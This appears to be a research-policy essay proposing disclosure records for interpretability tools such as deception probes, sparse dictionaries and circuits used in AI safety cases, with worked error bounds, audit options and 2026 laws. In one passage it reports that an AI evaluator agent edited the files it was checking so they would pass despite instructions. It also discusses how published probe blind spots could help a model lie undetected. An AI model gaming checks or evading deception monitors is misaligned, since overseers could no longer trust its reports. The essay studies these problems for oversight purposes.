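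Published protocols disagree most about how to report failures. The reviewers of DeepMind's case ask developers for "example failures or near-misses". Examples help readers understand how a tool fails, but the maker picks them, and they don't show how often it fails. Three missed lies could be three out of four or three out of 400. Lan and colleagues come closer to what a reviewer needs, since they want researchers to test on random or complete sets of cases and report the negative ones. The record would require the number of failures, the number of cases tried and how the maker chose those cases. Any examples should be a random sample of the failures.

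The record should also state how many concepts the makers of a dictionary looked for and how many they found. If they looked for 40 safety-relevant concepts and found a usable latent for 23, publishing both numbers and the names of the other 17 concepts would stop users from drawing conclusions about concepts that the dictionary doesn't cover. Such gaps are likely. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the latents in a larger one were missing from a smaller one.

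The search record is the entry makers are least used to publishing. It lists the configurations, seeds and metrics they tried, the scores, the rule they used to pick the winner, and whether they rescored the winner on fresh data. The closest published precedent is the protocol Mahale proposes for circuit claims in regulatory filings, which tests how often defensible settings lead to the same conclusion. Under the protocol, the company would also disclose the code that turns a circuit into a claim and the number of runs it discarded under each setting. In Mahale's own experiment, the share of runs discarded ranged from 0.3% to 78% across the four metrics, so a single metric supplied 52% of the remaining circuits instead of the planned 25%.

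A search record covers only the settings the maker used, rather than all those somebody could have used, as Mahale's protocol does. It takes much less work to produce because the maker already has the results. Mahale also sets a pass mark: at least 80% of settings must agree, even at the loosest tolerance. Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding. The record has no pass marks because how much agreement is enough depends on the decision the safety case supports.

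A single summary number can't replace the list. Barez and colleagues measure sensitivity to settings as

$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{average score}}.$$

This number grows with the size of the search even if all candidates are equally good. With the noise Chanin measured for sparse probing, it would be about 0.038 for ten identical dictionaries and about 0.058 for sixty. A maker who searched more widely would therefore seem to have a less stable method.

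Users do part of the searching themselves after release, so the form needs a part for them to fill in.

### Assumptions, individual results and code

Lin and Liu list the assumptions behind each common method. Dictionary methods assume, among other things, that each latent stands for one concept and that the dictionary captures everything relevant to the behaviour. An absence claim depends heavily on the second assumption. For probes, they warn that if deleting a concept's direction changes nothing, the concept may be absent or it may be spread over many directions.

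For each assumption, the record should state a result that would refute it. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) proposes an easy way to do this. Authors would complete a sentence saying that their central claim "would be undermined by the following observation or experiment". Only 0.5% of the submissions it examined had an explicit sentence of this kind. The maker of a deception latent could write that its use as a detector would be undermined if it fired on fewer than a quarter of lies about refunds. Such a sentence is hard to copy from a template because it includes a number specific to one latent.

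Lin and Liu require a statement of assumptions only in papers that make causal claims. The record would also require one for absence claims, which may use no causal language. For example, concluding that a model told no lies because a probe flagged none assumes that the lies in the test resemble the lies in use, and a reviewer needs to know why the probe's maker believes that.

Good scores on several tests may not be enough to support a claim about mechanism. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that a description of an attention head's role, such as "tracks who is speaking", needs support from an intervention designed to test that role. It applies this requirement even to heads that matter to a behaviour, carry readable information about it, and restore it when researchers undo their ablation.

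With individual results and code, outsiders can find errors that they can't see in the summary. In Mahale's study, across all sizes together, the circuits led to conflicting statements more often than random sets of edges did, 73% of the time against 68%. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with 27% for the real circuits and 42% for the random ones. The mix of sizes had made the overall figure misleading, and readers could not have discovered this from that figure alone.

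Lan and colleagues give an invented example in which auditors check a study of how a model recognises heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The auditors easily reproduce the main plots. Then they replace the study's metric, the probability of the label "urgent", with the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent". Several components that had looked important now have almost no effect or the opposite effect. The auditors could do this only because they had the code, the prompts and the exact model. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) took a similar approach to 30 real pieces of interpretability research, by people and by AI agents, evaluating them by running checks as well as reading the write-ups.

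Some test cases are too dangerous to publish, such as transcripts in which a model explains how to make a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. At the first, authors publish what they safely can. At the second, they show sensitive material to a confidential panel, and the claim is "strong but qualified". At the third, nobody outside may see the material, and the claim can serve as background but can't justify a release. The same rule would suit a tool's record, allowing secrecy but limiting what users could conclude from the tool.

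### Entries for each type of tool

The experiments on dictionaries, probes and circuits each turned up facts that matter for one type of tool and are irrelevant to the others.

| Tool | Extra entry | Claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Sensitivity and false-positive rate of each recommended latent, on texts collected without looking at it | Presence, absence |
| Dictionary | Concepts for which the maker found no good latent | Absence |
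| Dictionary | Share of other seeds in which each recommended latent recurs | Absence |
| Probe | The threshold, and the data used to set it | Presence, absence |
| Probe | Whether each rate is per token, turn or conversation | Presence, absence |
| Probe | Who or what labelled the test cases, with an estimate of label error | Presence, absence |
| Circuit | Altered prompts and stand-in values for missing activations | Mechanism |
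| Circuit | How well the model does the task without the circuit | Mechanism |
| Circuit | Share of defensible settings that lead to the same conclusion | Mechanism |

For dictionaries and circuits, the proposed record broadly agrees with published advice. Lan and colleagues recommend checking a latent's recall, and Barez and colleagues ask whether features recur across seeds. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates dictionaries as failing on reproducibility and probes as passing, which is consistent with including a question about other seeds only for dictionaries.

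Barez and colleagues' priorities for probes include testing a probe's direction by intervention and looking for confounding factors, but not thresholds or false-positive rates. Lan and colleagues also recommend following a probe with causal interventions. This is good advice for someone who wants to know whether the model uses a concept. But a company that uses a probe as a monitor only needs it to catch lies, and a reliable correlation is enough for that. The record should therefore require interventions only when someone uses a probe to support a claim about mechanism.

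Natural language autoencoders don't fit any of the three types. The easiest solution is to treat each question asked about their descriptions as a probe. For example, the question "Does any description state that the model suspects it is being tested?" has a sensitivity, a false-positive rate and a threshold, like any other detector.

### How the requirements grow with the claim

Disclosure requirements should depend on what somebody wants to conclude from the tool. A hobbyist who uploads a dictionary for others to explore shouldn't have to measure its sensitivity to deception.

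| Claim | Example | Entries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | These latents may be worth a look | Model, site and version; intended claims; code |
| Presence | The model represents being tested | Also results and baselines, false positives, and the search record |
| Mechanism | This circuit produces the refusals | Also assumptions, results for each prompt, and the circuit entries |
| Absence | The model doesn't deceive customers | Also missed cases in the setting of use, and expiry conditions |

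The rows show how the disclosure burden grows, but a claim requires only the entries that apply to its tool. For example, a company that reports only that its monitor found nothing does not have to describe a circuit. If the company says it removed a behaviour by deleting a circuit, it is making both a mechanism claim and an absence claim and needs the entries for both.

Absence claims need the most disclosure because false ones are harder to catch than false presence claims. When a tool finds nothing, usually nobody investigates further. A report of a suspicious latent gives other people something to investigate, as when Anthropic's researchers searched the training data to explain why a model was answering in Russian.

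Vishwarupe and colleagues use a similar filter. The first question on their checklist is whether the paper makes a frontier safety claim. This takes minutes to answer, and only authors who answer yes complete the rest, which may take several hours. A filter based on wording, like Lin and Liu's, is easier to avoid, since an author can write "is associated with" and leave readers to infer a stronger claim. Joshi and colleagues describe this gap between the quantity a paper's story implies and the quantity its method recovers. For a shared tool, it is better to filter by the conclusion the safety case draws. If that conclusion goes beyond what the maker's record supports, the user has to supply the missing entries or weaken the claim.

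### Example: a latent that never fired

Suppose a company downloads a dictionary with a latent labelled "deception" and runs it on 2,000 independent transcripts of its assistant talking to customers. The latent fires in none of them. The company wants to claim in its safety case that the assistant rarely deceives anyone.

The count by itself supports a claim about the latent. By the rule for zero events, the latent fires in at most 3/2,000 of such transcripts, or 0.15%, with 95% confidence. *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (2026) applies a similar bound to AI systems that fill in records, where an error rate of 1.98% is still possible after no errors in 150 records. Even the claim about the latent relies on the entry for model, site and version, because the latent's failure to fire is meaningless if the company attached the dictionary to the wrong layer.

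To get a bound on deception, the company has to divide this figure by the latent's sensitivity, as with the probe that flagged none of 20,000 conversations. The company can't calculate the bound if the maker didn't disclose that sensitivity.

Now suppose the record gives a sensitivity of 40% and shows that it holds for this model in customer service. The bound is then 0.15% / 0.4 = 0.375%, or about one transcript in 267. The reviewer should also check the counts behind the 40%. If the latent fired in 16 of 40 deceptive test transcripts, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 25% to 57%. At 25%, the bound is 0.6%, or about one in 167. By chance, the bound from the company's count can be wrong 5% of the time and the low end of the interval can be too high 2.5% of the time, so the combined bound holds with at least 92.5% confidence.

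| What the reviewer learns | Entry that reveals it | Upper bound on deceptive transcripts |
|---|---|---:|
| No firings in 2,000; sensitivity unknown | None | No bound |
| Sensitivity is 40% in customer service | Results | 0.375% |
| The 40% is 16 out of 40 | Failures with counts | 0.6% |
| The latent was the best of ten on those 40 | Search record | At least 0.52% |
| The 40 transcripts were role-play | Results for each case | No bound |
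| The company has fine-tuned the model since | Expiry conditions | No bound |

The 0.52% comes from the formula for the best of several noisy scores. If ten latents each caught 29% of deceptive transcripts and their errors were independent, the best one would appear, on average, to catch about 40% of a sample of 40. Dividing 0.15% by 0.29 gives 0.52%, and allowing for sampling error would raise it further.

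The false-positive rate helps check the setup. If the recorded rate is 0.5% per transcript, the company should have seen about ten false alarms. The chance of seeing none is below 1 in 20,000, so something is probably wrong with the setup. If the rate is 0.01%, seeing no false alarms is expected.

The company has to supply some of the facts, including whether the transcripts are independent. If they came from 200 customers with ten conversations each, and results from the same customer had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 364 independent transcripts, and the bound at 40% sensitivity would be about 2.1%. The company also has to say how many deception-related latents it examined. If it examined five and reported only the one that never fired, the other four may be evidence against its claim.

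The hardest part is showing that the 40% holds in customer service, which requires deceptive transcripts from that setting. If deception is as rare as the company claims, real examples will be hard to find, so the transcripts would probably come from stress tests, such as giving the assistant a broken refund tool and recording what it tells the customer. Deception under that kind of pressure may be easier to detect than ordinary deception, which would make the true bound higher. Even a bound of 0.375% allows up to 3,750 deceptive conversations per million.

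### What each deletion would cost

Makers may object that this record is too long. Lan and colleagues favour standards but want them to cover only minimal requirements and to serve as "guides, not doctrines". The record has eight common entries and three for the type of tool, far fewer than the 30 items each in CONSORT and STARD, though several of its entries would be split into multiple items there. Anyone who still wants to shorten the list should consider what problems could then go unnoticed.

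| Deleted entry | Error that could pass |
|---|---|
| Model, site and version | The company reads the wrong layer and reports that it found nothing |
| Intended claims | A dictionary made for exploration ends up as a safety case's main evidence |
| Results and baselines | A latent that fires on the word "lie" passes for a detector of lying |
| Failures with counts | The reviewer accepts 0.375% when the data support only 0.6% |
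| Search record | The reviewer accepts 0.375% for a latent that was the best of ten |
| Assumptions | The company deletes a circuit, and another part of the model keeps the behaviour going |
| Expiry conditions | The safety case applies an old bound to a fine-tuned model |
| Results for each case, and code | A sensitivity of 40% hides 70% in English and 10% in Spanish |

The last error is larger than it looks. If half of the 2,000 transcripts are in Spanish, the bound for Spanish-speaking customers is (3/1,000) / 0.1 = 3%, which is eight times the figure in the safety case.

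The intended claims entry takes only a few sentences to write, so it is worth including even though it is the least necessary entry and a careful reviewer could work out most of it from the others. The count of missed cases takes much more work, because somebody has to collect and label deceptive transcripts, but absence claims require it. A maker who can't do that work can still publish everything else and write "not measured" next to sensitivity, which would tell a reviewer that the tool can't yet support an absence claim.

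## Who would check the disclosures, and at what cost

Toolmakers fill in their own disclosure records. They might leave an entry blank, make a mistake in the code, report only one of the fifty probes they trained, or test a tool on lies quite unlike the ones its users worry about. The trials at medical journals suggest that a form won't prevent these problems unless somebody checks it.

### Five ways to check a record

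| Check | Would usually catch | Would usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a journal or conference | Blank entries; conclusions that go beyond the results | Mistakes in code that nobody runs; unreported probes |
| Rules set by a hosting platform | Blank entries; files that don't fit the named model | False answers |
| Registration before the evaluation | Registered tests with no published results; switched metrics | Private trial runs before registration |
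| Hidden test set run by a third party | Scores inflated by selection or by coding mistakes | Settings that the test doesn't cover; its own labelling errors |
| Audit by a safety institute or private firm | Unreported runs, if auditors see the computing records | Whatever the company manages to hide |

Journals and conferences already have reviewers, so a few extra questions would add little work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic papers report the AI models they test, proposes a checklist with three core items, including the exact model version. Most authors would need about 500 characters to answer all three. Submission portals could require the answers, and reviewers could judge whether the answers support the paper's conclusions. But many shared tools, such as Kroonen AI's dictionary, are released without a paper to review.

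A hosting platform such as Hugging Face could reach those tools by refusing uploads with blank entries. It could also run cheap automatic tests. A script comparing cards with files, for example, would have caught the wrong model name on the Gemma Scope 2 card, because the named model's activation vectors differ in length from the actual model's. But no script can detect an invented sensitivity figure, and makers who dislike the form can post their files elsewhere.

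Registries make selective reporting easier to spot, because anyone can see which registered tests have no published results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites an existing protocol for registering AI evaluations, Carro and colleagues' *PREP-Eval* (2025). But a maker can still try several quick tests before registering one, and somebody has to compare the registry with the published results.

The number of probes the maker tried in private matters much less with a hidden test set, because none of those attempts used the hidden transcripts. The circuit benchmark MIB already uses a hidden test set. The best of many submissions would still look better than it is, so the organiser has to limit the number of submissions and publish that number next to the score.

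Only an audit can check most of the search record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends giving auditors secure access to information that companies don't publish, including how they allocate their computing power. If a company trained sixty dictionaries, the sixty training runs should appear in those records. But the paper defines four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible and the lowest as the best of current practice. An audit today would therefore be more likely to catch a careless omission than a deliberate one.

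A hidden test set looks like the best value for probes, because it replaces the figure the maker reported with a new measurement. Audits make more sense for companies whose safety cases rely heavily on a tool.

### Continuous review by researchers

In July 2026, Lan and colleagues presented a different approach at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They want researchers to keep reviewing interpretability work after publication.

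The first is the public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms. Much of this material already exists but is hard to find. After "Interpretability in the Wild" came out, a researcher wrote in a forum comment that another kind of test recovered only a fraction of the original effect for the paper's circuit. Newcomers may never see such a comment, and discussions on chat servers can disappear. To attract contributors, the platform would give them public credit for reviews and partial results that don't amount to a paper.

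The second part is a set of guidelines based on these discussions. A user might propose that every circuit study should run a certain test, and link to studies where that test exposed a mistake. Others would argue for or against the proposal with their own evidence. Researchers would update the guidelines continuously, and professional auditors could consult them.

The third part traces what each claim depends on, down to individual plots and assumptions. Language models would do much of the tracing, and people would check their work. If somebody refutes an assumption, software lowers the rating of every claim that relied on it and alerts the people following those claims. This could be very useful for safety cases, because a company that relied on a latent's 40% sensitivity would be alerted if another team found that the test transcripts were mislabeled.

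Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give "a false sense of rigor". Their hypothetical heart-attack study, for example, would have passed a checklist that had no question about the metric.

They also have reasons for not finalising the standards yet. Researchers still disagree about what good practice is, so rules written now could lock in early mistakes. Methods also change quickly, and official revisions are slow. And an auditing system needs to be tried out and improved before anyone trusts it. But they want drafting to start now, because the field would be harder to organise once it has grown.

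The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved enforcement. Even if the platform became popular, reviewers would probably focus on famous results and might never check the dictionary behind one company's safety case.

### The case for binding minimum standards

Voluntary disclosure puts honest makers at a disadvantage. If one maker reports that its probe catches 40% of lies and another reports only an AUROC of 0.98, the second probe looks better, even if it catches fewer lies in use. A rule that applies to both makers would remove this disadvantage and give reviewers a standard to enforce.

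The argument that the field is too young applies more to methods than to facts. Researchers may well change their minds about the best ablation or the best score for a dictionary. But whatever method comes next, a reviewer will need to know which layer a probe reads, how many lies it missed and how many probes its maker trained. Lan and colleagues themselves expect general approaches such as patching and steering to last. One of the precedents they cite is MIAME, a standard for the minimum that biologists must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once.

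Waiting also has a downside, because companies already use these tools. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they act too late. California chose to require disclosure first, partly to gather evidence for later rules. The think-tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

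Binding rules may lead toolmakers to copy standard answers from each other or stop publishing tools. A bad requirement is also hard to remove once lawyers and auditors have built their work around it. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

Lan and colleagues also want minimal requirements, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether anyone should have to follow them yet. A reasonable compromise would be to make a few factual entries compulsory whenever somebody uses a tool to support a safety claim, and to leave the choice of tests and scores to guidelines that researchers can revise. Toolmakers could still answer "not measured" for a compulsory entry.

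### Checking by running the code

Software could do some of the checking. *The Story is Not the Science* tests MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that evaluates interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. The agent judged 30 research outputs: ten attempts by AI agents to replicate known results, ten agent-run studies of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm, and ten repositories published by people. It used a checklist of 23 yes-or-no items covering whether the conclusions matched the results, whether the results were reproducible, and whether they carried over to new models or data. Three of the paper's authors judged the same outputs with the same checklist, one person per output.

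MechEvalAgent agreed with these experts on 89% of the items about coherence and 81% of the items in each of the other two groups. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they had found and another 51 they had missed.

The agreement rates are less impressive than they sound. With 23 items and 30 outputs, there were at most 690 judgments, so if each failure was one failed item, an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with the experts about 87% of the time. The failure counts are better evidence. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the failures the experts found and reported 51 that they hadn't. If those 51 are real, the experts caught only 63% of all known failures. The experts gave the agent's reports an average of more than 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of the 51 are real, although they were rating their own system. If the agent and the experts missed failures independently, both missed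 about 15 more (20 × 51 / 67). The true number is probably higher, since some failures are hard for anyone to spot.

Several kinds of failure came to light when the agent tried to run or reproduce the work:

- Different numbers: a study of how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The original code had scored only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention.
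- Broken code: typical causes were missing packages and arrays of the wrong shape. One published repository included a notebook that wouldn't open.
- Missing files: without them, nobody could reproduce a key result.
- Empty tests: some validation code checked only whether an item was on a list, not whether it was valid for the task.

A careful reader of the code could have found some of these, including the 20 examples, but reviewers seldom have time. When the evaluator could read only the report, its judgments still matched the experts' on about 85% of the coherence items. Agreement fell to 26% on reproducibility, partly because the evaluator tended to mark too many items as failures. More than 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, though many of these were small errors that the research agents fixed in the next block of code.

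People are still needed, because they found 20 failures that the agent missed, such as a neuron's score that supposedly covered a whole task but came from only one part of it. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. Users of such a checker should give it a copy of the files and compare that copy with the original afterwards.

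Even a better agent would also miss some problems if it only ran the code. Running Apollo Research's released script would have reproduced the published 96% sensitivity of its deception probe, because the script contained the mistake. To find it, Cooney and colleagues had to compare the code with the method it was supposed to implement. And if a maker builds fifty probes but publishes the code for only one, someone who runs that code would learn nothing about the other forty-nine.

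### Labour, secrecy and evasion

The experts in the MechEvalAgent study needed an average of 2.2 hours per output, while the agent took under 30 minutes for agent-written work and about an hour for repositories by people. At 2.2 hours each, one person could check a hundred tools in about six weeks. Reviewing a whole safety case takes far longer. The review of Google DeepMind's case took four person-months. The reviewers write in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information first. A disclosure record might save some of that time.

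The maker's biggest expense would be collecting and labelling deceptive transcripts. A team of two can't easily afford this, and small teams might stop releasing tools if every maker had to do it. A shared hidden test set would also help, because one institute could collect the transcripts once and test everybody's probes on them. Hobbyists whose tools support no safety claim would be exempt.

Large companies can afford the work but may dislike the publicity. DeepMind's reviewers worried that their own criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases. Nobody seems to have measured how many releases a disclosure rule would prevent. Preventing a release like Gemma Scope 2 would be a real loss, because outsiders could not test the tool.

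Companies also have legitimate secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, then publishing a summary. DeepMind's reviewers want developers to state at least that the withheld evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument. This seems reasonable for training data or internal prompts. But a competitor would probably gain little from knowing a probe's threshold, its error rates or the number of probes the maker tried, so secrecy is a weak reason for leaving those out.

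Publishing a tool's failures might also help people evade it. A list of lies that a probe misses would help someone who wants a model to lie undetected, and the list could end up in the training data of later models. Publication adds less risk for a probe that anyone can download than for a company's private monitor, because an attacker can already run the public probe on their own texts and find its blind spots.

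Staged access would reduce the risk in both cases. The maker would publish the number of failures for each kind of deception, show the transcripts to vetted reviewers, and keep a separate set hidden for future tests. However, the public couldn't check the labels, and even the counts could help an attacker. For example, an attacker could exploit the fact that a tool misses most lies about refunds in Spanish, but a company with Spanish-speaking customers needs to know it, and that probably matters more.

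### What the law requires in 2026

No law or code in force in 2026 appears to require anything as detailed as the proposed record.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force; the Code is optional | Outside evaluators get access to a model's activations |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers publish the results of their risk assessments |
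| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Much the same as California's |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Starts in January 2027 | Yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies hire outside auditors |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can follow the Code or show compliance in another way. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's provisions on outside evaluators, who should get adequate access to the model, for example to its activations and gradients. The provisions allow exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. An evaluator with this access could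 run a probe, but the provisions don't require whoever made the probe to disclose its error rates.

Developers in California must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which third parties took part. New York's law moved towards this model before it took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version replaced a required protocol detailing developers' testing procedures with a general framework.

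According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents, although companies may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditors must judge whether the company complied with the law, including its own published framework. If that framework never mentions the sensitivity of a probe, they may have no reason to ask about it. Developers must also publish their risk assessments, but only as summaries. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover an unsupported claim that a model doesn't deceive its developers. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a company that never received the probe's error rates could probably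 use that defence.

More auditors are on the way. California passed laws in September 2026 to set up independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The registry doesn't have to be fully running until 2029. In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

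These rules mainly concern the developers of the most powerful models. The Illinois audits, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue who train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They don't cover a hobbyist who publishes a dictionary or a small company that downloads it to check a customer-service assistant. The company's customers could still demand a disclosure record in their contracts. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that governments build audit requirements into procurement.
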